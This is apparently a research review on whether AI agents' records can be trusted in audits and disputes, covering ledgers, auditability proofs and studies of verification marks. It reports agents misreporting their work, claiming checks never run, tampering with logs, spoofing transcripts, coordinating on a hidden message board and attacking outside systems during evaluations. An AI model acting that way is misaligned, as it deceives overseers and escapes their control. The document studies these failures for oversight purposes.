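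Gemini flagged 85 percent of the altered records, but it also flagged 42 percent of the unaltered ones. Claude separated the two groups best but still missed about half of the alterations. If 50 of a company's 1,000 records contained a careful alteration, Claude would, at the same rates, flag about 24 of them and about 49 of the unaltered records, so about two in three flags would be false alarms.

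Omissions were especially hard to spot. The team asked two examiners, Claude and DeepSeek, outright whether the records from the aider experiment were faithful. Claude called 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 honest ones. DeepSeek doubted 8 of the 14 incomplete records and 11 of 14 honest ones. Invented text was easier to spot when the question was direct. Claude flagged the false paragraph in all 14 records when asked outright, but when asked only what had happened in the run, it quoted that paragraph every time as the agent's report. An auditor who uses a model to read records should therefore ask it directly whether they are faithful, which takes almost no extra effort.

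### How a second writer works

A harness has to contact the model and has to act on files and programs. Dai and colleagues place a second writer at both points, where it keeps its own account of the same events:

1. A logging proxy sits between the harness and the model and stores every request and every reply.
2. Another program logs every process that starts and every file that changes.
3. Both write to an append-only ledger outside the harness, and a public service timestamps its latest entry.
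4. A small program copies the harness's record while the harness is writing it, so that later edits show.
5. After the run, software splits the record into units, such as one piece of the model's text, the details of one tool call or one tool result.
6. The software looks in the record for each unit in the ledger. If one is missing, the harness omitted it.
7. The software looks in the ledger for each unit in the record. If one is missing, the harness invented or rewrote it. The study calls this the reverse check.

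If the retailer's harness left the warehouse's email out of the invoice record, the ledger would still contain the request that passed the email to the model, so step 6 would reveal the omission. An auditor could also check the record's `shown` field, which readers must otherwise take on trust, by looking for the full email in the logged requests.

Each harness needs its own short set of rules, because formats differ and a harness legitimately writes some text itself, such as error messages. The comparison also needs software, since giving examiners the ledger along with the record did not lead them to name the fault more often.

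### How many falsehoods the second writer caught

| Test | Falsehoods reported | Clean records flagged by the reverse check |
|---|---|---|
| aider made to write falsely | 28 of 28 | 0 of 28 |
| Primary runs, with the original record available for comparison | 98 of 115 | Not measurable |
| DeepSeek runs, one record at a time | 109 of 115 | 37 of 115, or 1 with exemptions added later |
| GPT-5.5 runs on three harnesses, rules fixed in advance | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
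| GPT-5.5 runs on the other two harnesses, same rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The DeepSeek runs were the first realistic test because, as in a real audit, there was only the disputed record and no original to compare it with. The detection rate was high, but the false alarms are harder to interpret. The reverse check flagged 37 of 115 clean records when it used only the exemptions the team had named beforehand. Most of these flags concerned a run's last tool result, which some harnesses save but never send back to the model. The team then extended an exemption to cover more such cases, and only one flag remained. That result is a poor guide to future false alarms because the team changed the exemption after seeing the data.

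For the GPT-5.5 runs, the team fixed every rule before the first run, and the reverse check flagged none of the 84 clean records. The check for omissions reported missing tool calls in 15 of them, but SWE-agent had in fact dropped those calls. When the team compared 199 clean records with the ledger from a different run, the reverse check flagged all of them, so the rules were strict enough to catch these mismatches.

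Zero false alarms in 84 records is compatible with a true rate of up to 3.5 percent, by the same formula used for a clean payment history. At that rate, a retailer that makes 6,000 payments a year could face about 210 false alarms. Adding the 56 later records lowers the limit to about 2 percent. Both limits assume the runs are independent, although they all repeat the same fourteen tasks.

The overhead looks manageable. The ledger needs to hold about 1.08 times as much data as the records it checks. The team's version stored 2.78 times as much, because two harnesses rewrite their whole file at every step and the copying program kept each version. The proxy typically delayed each model call by about a millisecond. A model trying to evade the checks found one weakness, which a small repair fixed in a second round.

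### What a second writer misses

The reverse check ignores the prompts that a harness writes, because nobody outside the harness witnesses where they came from. For example, if the retailer's harness sent the model a message saying that the finance manager had approved €18,000, the ledger would show that the harness sent the message, but not that the manager had approved the amount. The authorization server's log would be much better evidence of the approval.

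A harness could also give the model and the record the same false result. In one experiment, the team set up a harness to change a failed test result to a pass before it reached either the model or the record, so the log of model traffic also showed a pass. But the second writer had logged the test program's exit code, a number that indicates success or failure to the operating system. This exposed the change in all 11 runs where the harness turned a failure into a pass, with no false alarms in 14 honest runs.

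Exit codes work well for software tests but would not help with the chairs. If the harness changed the warehouse's date from 19 May to 14 May before passing the email on, the program that fetched the email could still return a success code. Someone would have to compare the email the agent received with the copy on the mail server to find the change.

Whoever runs the ledger could rewrite it too. If the retailer ran both the harness and the second writer, the supplier would again have to trust the retailer. The model provider may hold its own copies of the model calls, which can be compared with the ledger. For the 84 GPT-5.5 runs on three harnesses, Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 model calls, and every one matched the ledger exactly. For the two harnesses they tested later, the provider returned copies of only 426 of 584 calls. They checked only one provider,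 and copies that a provider deletes after a few weeks would be no use in a dispute that starts months later.

### Agents that report checks they never ran

A second writer can prove that the model wrote "all tests pass", but the statement may still be false. If an agent misreports its own work, even a complete and accurate record will include the false report.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, examined 435 reports that coding agents wrote during real sessions with developers. In 162 of the reports (37 percent), at least one claim about the agent's work contradicted the session's records or went beyond what they supported.

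Complete inventions seem to be a small part of the problem. In a separate set of 339 claims that agents had withdrawn after a user objected, 13 misreported which actions the agent took or when, 21 misreported the result of a check, and 235 overstated what the work had achieved, often after real edits and tests. For example, one agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the program it was meant to run in, then assured the user that the program would start without hanging, but it hung when the user tried it.

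A coverage field in the record could have exposed this error. Another agent announced that a fix was "deployed and healthy" when the healthy result came from the previous version. A reader would need to know which version each check examined to catch that mistake.

Some agents claim to have done checks that they never did. In *AgentSWE* (2026), AI agents built other agents and reported on the results. Six of their reports made claims that the evidence did not support. In four of these, the builder said that its code worked or that it had verified the code, but the final version or the relevant part had never run. The evidence contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. An agent's admission of failure therefore seems to be better evidence than its claim of success.

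*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a research agent that reported an extra check on its analysis of two historical texts. The agent claimed to have catalogued 30 passages in one and 14 in the other, but its code contained no such catalogue. It also claimed to have worked from the full texts, but the versions it had fetched were incomplete. An AI judge that never compared the report with the code gave the report full marks.

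How often this happens depends heavily on the task and on what researchers count. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) cites a benchmark in which about 80 percent of the inspected cases contained invented or invalid experimental results. It also warns that most such evidence comes from expert reviewers or a single AI judge, and that few studies distinguish invented numbers from real numbers attributed to the wrong experiment. Someone searching the logs would find a misattributed number there and might think it was confirmed, so a record has to link each number to the run that produced it.

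Other results are more reassuring. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), two coding agents ran the test suite before their final message in all 288 steps that the author could check. In *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), Chen, Zhao and colleagues gave coding agents tasks with obstacles such as read-only files, and let them mark their work as unverified when they finished. Some agents still claimed success that the record did not support, but two of the eight models, both versions of Qwen3-Coder, chose "unverified" by default when only outside help could remove the obstacle. An option like this, or the "skipped" result in Agent Evidence, may help an agent report that a check did not happen.

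Software can catch many false reports by comparing them with the session's records. Yang and colleagues built a detector that found 87 percent of the unfaithful claims in their sample, and 91 percent of its alarms were correct. The same model found 60 percent when simply asked to look for unfaithful claims. But the detector relies on the harness's transcript being true. It would have accepted aider's false paragraph if a harness had also invented a matching test result, so it works best on a transcript that a second writer has already checked.

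### Reasoning that never reaches the record

Investigators often rely on a model's written reasoning to explain why it did something, but that reasoning is becoming less dependable. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and are also better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. The institute does not think other methods can fully replace visible reasoning yet. In May, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) had already described in *Loss of Oversight* how AI systems may become harder to audit, monitor and investigate.

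A second writer can't recover reasoning that the model never wrote down, because the ledger contains only what passed between the model and the harness. If the invoice agent had decided to leave the conflicting dates out of its message to the manager, the ledger would show that the model received both emails and sent a message that didn't mention the conflict. An investigator could establish that the model had the information and left it out, but might have to guess why.

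### Who wrote the records behind two incident investigations

Two investigations in 2026 show how much this matters outside the laboratory. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices trying to understand the agents' behaviour, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

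The investigators were independent, but OpenAI had run the evaluation and held the evidence they went there to see. According to the report, OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions except where the report notes it. That assurance covers only the published text, so it doesn't show that OpenAI's systems had recorded everything, or that six days gave the investigators enough time to find what mattered.

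The agents had also interfered with the evidence. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes that they tried to trick the evaluation's scoring software, including by attempting to tamper with logs. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, a secondary account, reports that 7 percent of the transcripts examined were spoofed. An investigator can identify a spoofed transcript by comparing it with another source or by noticing something odd in it, but the examiners who missed half of the altered records show that the second method is unreliable.

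Hugging Face could provide another source, because its forensics team reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions from logs. If those logs came from Hugging Face's own systems, OpenAI's software did not write them. They would cover what the agents did to Hugging Face but not what the agents told one another.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published by Anthropic in September 2026, covers four incidents in which Claude models got into real outside systems during tests, after being told that they were in a simulation. Anthropic both made the models and judged their behaviour, presumably from transcripts of the tests.

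The main findings of the two investigations differ in how directly records can support them:

| Finding | Observed or inferred | What could confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,200 of OpenAI's agents used an unsanctioned message board | Observed, by counting agents in stored messages | A copy of the messages that OpenAI does not control |
| About 700 of them joined the attack | Partly inferred, since someone must decide what counts as joining | Hugging Face's logs, for agents that reached its systems |
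| The agents mainly wanted to learn how the evaluation was scored | Inferred from messages, reasoning and actions | Experiments that change how the scoring works |
| Claude models got into outside systems in four cases | Observed | The logs of the affected organisations |
| The models discounted evidence that the systems were real | Inferred, mainly from what they read and wrote | Repeated tests with stronger or weaker evidence |
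| The models did not try to conceal their actions | Inferred from finding no such attempt | A second, complete account of each run |

The last finding is the hardest to check. It relies on the records including everything the models did, and on the models' reasoning revealing any intention to hide something. Anthropic may well be right, and it did publish its unflattering judgement that the behaviour was misaligned. But an outsider has no independent way to confirm that nothing is missing from the records.

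### Giving the records to an outside custodian

Emirdag requires the independent custodian of an agent's records to have no financial or operational interest in how the agent behaves. Before admitting a record, the custodian checks its signature and confirms that it follows on from the previous one. An insurer or regulator can later verify the record without help from the company that runs the agent. *Evidence Envelope Specification v0.1* (Emirdag, 2026) describes the same design more fully.

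Such a custodian would keep the retailer from rewriting the invoice record later, but the retailer's software would still capture each event, remove personal data and sign the result before the custodian received it. In the aider experiment, the harness wrote 28 false records at the moment of capture, so a custodian would have accepted and preserved them all.

The specification's last verification step checks that the records' sequence numbers have no gaps, and the specification describes a pass as "no omissions". That description is too strong, because the check can't reveal an action that the harness never submitted. Kamimura's numbered records have the same limitation.

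VERIDIC, the company that published the specification, keeps editorial control of it until a neutral committee takes over. Its custody service is proprietary, but other companies may also offer custody. If the retailer chooses and pays its custodian, as companies do with auditors, the custodian would have a commercial reason to keep the retailer happy, even with no stake in the agent.

The two designs would work better together. Emirdag leaves the method of capture open and accepts a proxy that intercepts the agent's traffic, much like the one in the Hearsay study. If the custodian ran that proxy, it would see the model's requests and replies directly, rather than relying on the retailer's account of them. But the custodian would also see every email and contract that the agent read, which many companies would be reluctant to allow.

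Nobody needs to build any of this for a €900 dispute. The supplier has a copy of the email it sent, the bank has a record of the payment, and the authorization server may have logged the manager's approval. Each is a second account of one part of the task. A proxy's ledger would be most useful for showing whether the model received the warehouse's email, which none of these records shows.

### A trial that could settle the question

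The evidence for second writers comes from one research team, which ran both the harnesses and the ledger. Every task involved code and took at most seven minutes. An accounts agent may work for hours, read scanned documents, wait for people and pass work to other companies' agents. The rules for splitting up records might produce many more false alarms under those conditions, and each update to a harness could break the rules.

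A convincing trial would test second writers in ordinary business use, with an operator that works for neither the company running the agent nor the vendor of its harness. The operator would publish its rules before receiving any records, and another party would secretly remove information from copies of some records and add false information. The published results should include the planted changes that the operator missed, the false alarms, the cost of handling private data and the gaps that harnesses left by accident.

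If such trials showed that harnesses rarely drop or invent anything, an unconfirmed record would deserve more trust than it does now, at least when nobody had a motive to falsify it. But if losses like SWE-agent's 9 percent were common, auditors would have good reason to discount any record with only one writer. To show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 1 in 1,000 honest records cause a false alarm, the operator would need about 3,000 honest records, or roughly half a year of the retailer's payments, with no false alarms.

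## Can a record settle a claim about what an agent did?

Suppose the retailer tells its insurer that a manager approves every payment above €10,000. Even if a second writer has confirmed every entry in the retailer's records, the insurer may be unable to check that statement. The entries may lack a field needed for the check, cover only some of the payments, or come from a period when the retailer had a different rule. Two papers from one research group examine what is needed to test such statements. In April 2026, Nian and colleagues set out what an auditor needs to judge a single action, and in October, Zhao extended the method to claims about many actions.

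### What an auditor needs for one verdict

Nian and colleagues divide an audit verdict into five parts: the action, its context, whether it followed a stated policy, who was responsible, and what protects the evidence. Each part requires something different from the system that keeps the record.

| Requirement | Auditor's question | How the invoice record could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What did the agent do? | It lists the payment without the amount or payee |
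| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | It leaves out an earlier attempt that a policy check blocked |
| Policy checkability | Did the action follow the policy? | It has no field for the approver |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | It names the accounts agent but not whoever gave it the task |
| Evidence integrity | Could someone have changed the record? | It sits in a database that staff can edit |

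The paper defines measures for each requirement. The two for action recoverability are:

```
action coverage = relevant actions in the record / all relevant actions
record fidelity = average share of needed fields kept,
                  over the actions in the record
```

If an agent makes ten payments and the log lists all ten but keeps only one of five needed fields for each, coverage is 10/10 and fidelity is 1/5. If the log instead has full details of two payments and omits the other eight, coverage is 2/10 and fidelity is 5/5. An auditor can't calculate coverage from the log alone, because the denominator includes any actions the log missed.

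Nian and colleagues call a system auditable if it meets the minimum a company sets for each requirement. They give no guidance on choosing these minimums.

### How one missing field can block a whole class of policies

Nian and colleagues limit their method to rules that software can check, such as "payments above €10,000 need a manager's approval". Checking each rule requires certain fields. The auditor gathers every surviving field about the relevant steps and can decide whether the rule was followed only if all the required fields are there. Otherwise the rule is undecidable, as the retailer's approval rule is when the record has no approver field.

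The proof takes a few lines, and Nian and colleagues admit that the result isn't deep, but its practical effect is large. If 12 of the retailer's 20 payment rules depend on who approved something, a record format without an approver field leaves at most 8 rules decidable. If the software never captured the approver, nobody can fill it in later. *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) describes a similar loss when one step of a workflow deletes evidence without marking the deletion, so that later checks cannot establish the truth.

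The result is a little too strict. Suppose a rule requires both a manager's approval and a payee in the supplier register, and the record has no approver field. If the record shows that the payee wasn't in the register, the payment broke the rule whether or not a manager approved it. The paper's definition would still class the rule as undecidable because the approver field is missing.

*Where Do Multi-Agent Systems Fail?* (Han, 2026) avoids this problem by considering every history that could have produced the surviving records. A violation is "supported" if the system broke the rule in all those histories, "ruled out" if it broke it in none, and "unknown" otherwise. The unregistered payee appears in every possible history of the payment, so the violation is supported.

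Han also proves that losing records can change a verdict to "unknown" but can't reverse it. Fewer records leave more possible histories, including all the original ones. If the system broke the rule in every history in the larger set, it also did so in every history in the smaller one. The result holds only if the auditor never treats a missing record as evidence that nothing happened.

### What the group measured

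Nian and colleagues support their argument with results from three tools that members of the group built. *Agent Audit* (2026) describes the first, which scans Python agent code and configuration files for security weaknesses before deployment. On six open-source agent projects, including OpenHands and SWE-agent, the tool reported 617 findings and rated 269 critical. About 64 percent concerned tools that accept unchecked input from the model.

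These figures are weak evidence about audits, because the tool didn't examine any records of what agents had done. Nian and colleagues argue that insecure software is unlikely to produce trustworthy records, which is plausible, but a program can have a security hole and still keep a complete log. The raw count also needs caution, because only 134 findings were in the tool's highest confidence tier. When the group ran a later version of the tool on OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, automatic sorting dismissed 615 of 680 findings as likely false positives.

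The second tool, Aegis, intercepts each tool call before it runs. It allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review, and writes a signed, hash-chained record. In 1,000 consecutive calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99 percent of the delays were at most 23.1 milliseconds. A language model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond, so few users would notice the delay. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks that the group had selected and wrongly flagged 1.2 percent of 500 harmless calls. It recorded which agent made a call but not the full chain of people and agents behind it.

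The third tool is for when the logs are gone and only the agents' final text survives. Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Only the Final Text Survives*, give each agent a secret key that slightly shifts its choice of words. An auditor with all the keys later moves a window along the text, finds which key fits best at each position, and marks where the best match changes. With four to six agents, the method attributed 82 to 87 percent of the text to the right agent.

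In a harder test, the researchers removed the agents' names from the transcripts and tried to identify which agent had caused a failure. Three search methods found the right agent in 21.5 to 24.5 percent of cases with the hidden signals and in 0 to 4.2 percent without them. With the names left in, they found the right agent in 33 to 54 percent of cases.

Even with the signals, the tool would blame the wrong agent at least three times out of four. It can suggest where to look, but it can't recover a lost approval or payment record. It also works only if every agent used its key when writing, and it doesn't cover attackers who forge the signals.

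The group has not combined the tools in a complete audit of one deployed system. The results suggest that recording before an agent acts is practical, but they don't show that an auditor could use the records to reach sound verdicts.

### Fixing the claim before anyone reads the records

Zhao calls a claim about an agent auditable when it specifies four things in advance:

1. the policy and its version
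2. the actions and period it covers
3. the records it requires, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes each one
4. the rule for reaching a verdict

Records can't settle the claim "our agent is safe", however many are kept, because nobody has said which entry would count against it. Setting the period and the rule for what counts against a claim in advance also stops a company from looking through its logs and then choosing its best month.

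Zhao applies the method to six claims that companies often make, including these four:

| Claim | Evidence needed | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| "The deployed agent is the one we documented" | Run records that identify the same versions of the model, tools and controls | Whether the documentation covers the controls |
| "Every external action is logged" | A match, in both directions, with a record that the agent doesn't write | Whether an action bypassed both records |
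| "The agent follows policy P" | The policy text in force, and records of actions and approvals | Rules that need interpretation, such as "discloses no identifying information" |
| "Our logs are complete and tamper-proof" | Valid signatures, a checkpoint that another party holds, and a record that the agent doesn't write | Events that no second record covers |

An auditor can reach one of three verdicts on a claim that every action met a policy. The claim is *contradicted* if the records show that at least one covered action broke the policy. It is *supported* if the evidence shows that the records include every covered action and that each action met the policy. Otherwise it is *undecidable*, and the auditor names the record that would have settled it.

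### A claim about emails

Zhao illustrates the verdicts with an invented firm whose document agent summarises files and emails them. The firm states that "a person approves every external email". Zhao turns this into the auditable claim that every external email the agent sent with an attachment in March 2026 met version 3 of policy P-7. The policy requires a grant from the firm's authorization server that names the recipient and the attachment's digest. A signed-in person must have approved the grant before the agent sent the email.

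The evidence comes from three logs: the agent's own, the authorization server's list of grants and the mail gateway's list of deliveries. Zhao considers five states of the evidence:

| State | What the auditor has | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A | Only the agent's configuration, which allows email to any domain and includes an approval step | March claim undecidable |
| B | An email for which all three logs match. The server recorded a person's approval at 10:02:11 and the gateway recorded delivery at 10:02:15 | This email met the policy |
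| C | An email to a press address. The agent logged a click on "confirm", the gateway logged the delivery, and the server's complete log contains no grant for it | This email broke the policy, so the March claim is contradicted |
| D | An email with no grant in the agent's log. A storage migration lost the server's log for that hour | This email undecidable |
| E | A signed agent log that lists three emails and passes verification, and a gateway log that lists four from the agent's account | Fourth email undecidable |

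In state A, the configuration shows what the agent could do but not what it sent. In state B, one good email isn't enough to support a claim about the whole month, so the auditor would have to match every other delivery to a grant.

The auditor finds no grant in either state C or state D, but the verdicts differ because of the server's log. In state C the log is complete for the period when someone could have issued the grant, so any grant would appear in it. The click doesn't help the firm, since P-7 requires a grant and the agent's own interface recorded the click. In state D someone might have issued a valid grant during the hour missing from the log, so the lack of a recorded grant doesn't establish a violation.

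The user may have wanted to send the email despite the verdict in state C. If the click was genuine, a person did approve the email, and the firm's original statement was true of it. The rewritten claim is stricter than the original in this respect but looser in others, because it ignores emails without attachments and lets one approval cover a batch. A buyer should therefore read the rewritten claim as well as the verdict.

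State D also gives a careless or dishonest company an advantage, because losing a log can change the verdict on a claim from "contradicted" to "undecidable". Zhao would report the lost log as a separate failure of record-keeping. An insurer could go further by stating in its contract that any payment without a surviving record of approval counts as unapproved.

In state E, the agent may have sent the fourth email by a route it doesn't log, its log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have sent the email from the same account. The auditor can't tell from the signature which explanation is correct.

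### Why identical records lead to the same verdict

Zhao proves that certain kinds of records can never support some claims. The proofs assume that the audited party, meaning the agent and the team that runs it, may leave actions out of its records but never records an action it didn't take. They also assume that independent writers, such as the mail gateway, accurately record whatever passes through them, and that the audited party can't alter or forge those records. When an independent writer records an approval from a signed-in account, the proofs assume that the account's holder gave it.

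A decision rule is *sound* if it answers "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when it is false. Suppose an auditor has the list of grants and the agent's log, but no gateway log. March could have gone in either of these ways:

```
                      History 1      History 2
Emails sent           a, b           a, b, c
Grants                for a and b    for a and b
Agent's log           a, b           a, b
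Claim                 true           false
```

The auditor reads the same records in both histories, so any rule based on those records must return the same verdict for both. "Supported" would be wrong in history 2 and "contradicted" would be wrong in history 1, so a sound rule has to return "undecidable". This is Zhao's lemma, and three corollaries follow.

No sound rule can support the claim that an agent took no forbidden action if the agent could always have taken one without changing any independent record. Suppose an agent sent no unapproved emails in a given month. It could have sent one and left it out of its own log. The records would be identical but the claim would be false, so a sound rule can't mark the claim "supported" from those records. A log from a gateway that every email must pass through would solve this, because it would list the extra email.

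**Authorization.** Suppose the policy requires a person to approve each email's recipient and attachment, but the independent records don't show this approval for one email. Perhaps only the agent recorded it, or the server's entry omits the recipient. The records could be identical in a second history where nobody approved that email. The claim of authorization is false in the second history, so no sound rule can support it in the first. The model bans invented entries only for actions, so the agent could have logged a false approval in either history.

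Signatures, hash chains and checkpoints protect only entries that someone has submitted. If the agent never submits email c to the log, the signed entries and their checkpoint are the same in both histories and pass verification. Better protection of the agent's own log therefore can't support a claim that the log is complete. *Record Sufficiency* (2026), a later paper on decision records, relies on this result.

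The corollaries give necessary but not sufficient conditions. A gateway log won't support the claim if the agent can also send email through a private account.

### A log that loses entries and still verifies

Records can also become incomplete when nobody is dishonest. *No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) tested software that decides whether an agent's tool calls may go ahead. The software saves each decision in a hash chain before answering, and returns an error if it can't save the decision. Shaw caused 13 kinds of fault, such as crashes, frozen processes and full disks, and compared the chain with a separate list of the client's requests and the answers it received. In 70 runs with 155,946 requests, every decision that reached the client was in the chain.

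Shaw then changed one database setting so that the software could answer before saving the decision to disk. In five runs with a database crash, seven decisions that clients had already received disappeared, at least one in each run, yet every shortened chain still passed verification.

With the safer setting, saving the entry took about 45 percent of the server's time for each decision, and one customer's chain could handle a median of about 58 decisions a second before delays became too long. That would be ample for the retailer's 6,000 payments a year. Shaw ran everything on one laptop, so other systems could have very different limits.

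Even the complete chain recorded only decisions, not whether the agent acted on them. It included 287 decisions for requests that never got an answer and 4,548 decisions that reached the client too late. An auditor who counted each recorded permission as a payment would overstate how many payments the agent had made.

*HANSARD* (2026), a proposed design for investigating agents, is meant to make omissions visible. It places outside witnesses at five points: model calls, tool calls, messages between agents, memory writes and delegation. Each witness numbers its own entries, so a missing entry leaves a gap in the sequence. This is stronger than the numbering in Emirdag's design, where the company's own software submits the entries, but it can't reveal an action on a channel that has no witness.

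### Why one exception is enough

A claim about every email is false if even one email broke the policy. To contradict the March claim, the auditor needs one email that the agent certainly sent and a complete log of grants that has no grant for that email. Zhao proves that the verdict is then correct in every history that fits the records, so it holds even if the agent's log has lost many other entries.

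To support the claim, the auditor must rule out every exception. If the gateway lists 4,000 deliveries and 3,999 match a valid grant, the claim is unsupported until someone resolves the last one. The auditor also needs reason to believe that the list includes every delivery.

Contradicting a claim is easier, but it can still be difficult. It usually requires showing that a grant did not exist, which also takes a complete log, though only of grants. In state D, losing one hour of that log was enough to prevent a finding against the firm.

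### If the audited party also invents entries

Zhao assumes that the audited party never records an action it didn't take, but Dai and colleagues showed that a harness can invent entries as well as omit them.

Zhao's three corollaries hold even if a harness can invent actions. More histories would then fit the same records, and extra possibilities can't make an unsupported claim supported. The proof about exceptions is less secure. In state C, the gateway shows that an email left the agent's account, but the auditor relies on the agent's own log to establish that the agent sent it. If the harness could have invented that entry, perhaps to blame the agent for an employee's email, the verdict might have to be "undecidable". A gateway that recorded which program sent each email would prevent this.

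The assumption that independent writers are accurate is also strong. The Post Office treated Horizon's figures as accurate when some were false. In Zhao's example, the "independent" records come from the firm's own identity and IT teams. Those teams are independent of the team that runs the agent, which may be enough for an internal audit, but a customer in a dispute with the firm would have good reason to want at least one record from outside it.

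### Whether the retailer knew about the conflicting dates

The supplier claims that the retailer knew the delivery dates conflicted and agreed to pay in full. "Knew" is too vague to test, but the supplier could propose the narrower claim that the finance manager received a message giving both dates before approving payment of invoice 0417. Zhao's definition requires a policy, and here the required content of the message can take the policy's place.

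The relevant record is the text sent to the manager. If the authorization server stored the approval request and that request contains both dates, the claim is supported. If the request contains only 14 May and a complete log shows no other message to the manager about the delivery, the claim is contradicted. The invoice record includes neither the message nor its digest, so the claim is undecidable from that record alone.

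This claim is easier to check than the one about March because it concerns only one payment, so the supplier doesn't need evidence about the retailer's other invoices. The verdict would still leave open the legal question of whether paying €18,000 amounted to agreeing to pay in full.

### The test that Zhao has not run

The email case is a teaching example, and Zhao has not tested the method on a working agent. To test it, Zhao proposes taking complete records that contain known violations, deleting fields, whole entries or the independent log, and re-signing the shortened agent log. Researchers would count correct verdicts, correct answers of "undecidable" and false findings of "contradicted", and measure how long each check takes.

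Han ran the closest experiment so far, on systems in which several agents share information. Han froze each run just before a chosen step and continued it three ways: unchanged, with one rule broken, and with the rule restored, so Han knew the correct verdict for each. In 43 of 72 cases where the system broke its rule for accepting evidence, it still gave the right final answer, so an auditor who checked only the answers would have missed most of the violations.

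Han then deleted records and asked a language model for a new verdict. When the deleted records were irrelevant, the model kept its verdict in all 287 valid comparisons on Han's own benchmark, but in only 13 of 28 on a workflow built by other people. It did answer "unknown" whenever Han deleted the decisive record. The tasks in the two sets differed, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but success on a researcher's own examples does not guarantee success on other workflows.

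*DEMM-Bench* (Solozobov, 2026) tested simpler ways of judging evidence on 64 synthetic cases, 56 of which lacked something needed to answer a question about a decision. A rule that accepted the evidence whenever it included a trace of the run was wrong in 48 cases. A rule that looked for a ledger entry or similar protected record accepted 40 cases, 32 of which were insufficient. Two stricter checklists made no such errors. Solozobov chose how many cases would be incomplete, so the error rates don't predict how often real auditors would go wrong, but they do show that the presence of a signed log alone establishes little.

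Zhao's proposed test would be more informative if it separately counted false "supported" verdicts, the errors most likely to hurt an insurer or a buyer. It should also include invented entries, since the proofs assume that no actions are invented. And it needs a comparison group of auditors who receive the same records without Zhao's worksheet, because experienced auditors may already ask for a second record and refuse vague claims.

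A further trial should test claims that companies have published against the records they already keep. If nearly all the verdicts were "undecidable", companies would learn which records to start keeping, but an insurer deciding on this year's policy would have little evidence to use.

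## Do readers take a verified record for proof of safety?

Someone choosing an AI agent to handle accounts is more likely to see the word "verified" on a sales page, or a green tick beside a payment, than the specification that states a record's limits. Browser padlocks, website privacy seals and content credentials on photographs have already raised the same problem. Studies of these marks suggest they can mislead in three ways: people may assume that an authentic record is also accurate, weak companies may seek a mark more eagerly than good ones, and people may treat a missing mark as a sign of guilt.

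### Taking an authentic record for a true one

From the 1990s, browsers displayed a padlock when the connection to a website was encrypted, so that nobody in between could read or alter the data. A dishonest shop could have a padlock too. In 2022, the Google researchers von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark surveyed 1,880 American Chrome users for *It builds trust with the customers*. Participants picked the padlock's meaning from a list. Only 11 percent expected a secure connection and nothing more. Another 59 percent expected a secure connection plus other protections, such as safety from phishing, and 30 percent expected only the other protections.

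Among participants who mentioned the padlock when explaining their judgement, 88 percent of those who misunderstood it found the shop trustworthy, compared with 75 percent of those who understood it. But only 44 percent of the people who saw a padlock mentioned it, and most participants judged the shop by its appearance and content.

Slides by von Zezschwitz and colleagues quote a 2021 report that 82.7 percent of phishing attacks used the certificates that make browsers show a padlock. Google replaced Chrome's padlock with a settings icon in September 2023. Chromium Blog's *An Update on the Lock Icon* (2023) says this was partly because people mistook the padlock for a sign that a site was safe, and partly because over 95 percent of page loads in Chrome on Windows were encrypted.

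Readers may take a signature on an agent's record for proof that the agent is safe. They may also read too much into content credentials. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) explains that credentials can pass validation and still contain arbitrary statements.

Experiments on media support this fear less than the padlock survey does. Feng, Ritchie and colleagues (2023), in *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions*, showed 595 people in the United States and Britain nine posts in an imitation Twitter feed, first without content credentials and then with them. Participants rated each post on five-point scales. In feeds that also contained faulty credentials, valid credentials on a deceptive post lowered trust by 0.15 points and belief in its claim by 0.25, probably because some of the credentials listed the edits that made the post deceptive,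 such as combining two photographs. At least some readers use damaging facts when a record states them readably.

Two smaller studies suggest the same conclusion. LeeYouk (2026), in *Unspectacular Feed*, showed 15 viewers posts with detailed records of how creators had used AI, and found that people who liked a record did not consistently trust the image. Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026), in *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, asked 47 people to mark the fake parts of speech recordings. A random half of the trials included a label stating that the clip came from "a verified source", which had no detectable effect on how much fake speech people found. However, people found only about 8 percent of the fake speech in the fully synthetic clips, so a misleading label could hardly have made them worse. They spent about 32 seconds less on labelled clips, which would matter if an auditor did the same.

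The strongest evidence that people follow a verification display comes from *Beyond "Made with AI"* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 81 people read short academic summaries, some true and some invented, and rated how factual each one was from 0 to 10. Some summaries had a panel with a count of verified claims, such as "5/5".

| Display | True summaries | Invented summaries | Gap |
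|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.78 | 6.28 | −0.50 |
| "Made with AI" banner | 6.70 | 5.04 | 1.66 |
| Count of verified claims | 8.08 | 3.93 | 4.15 |

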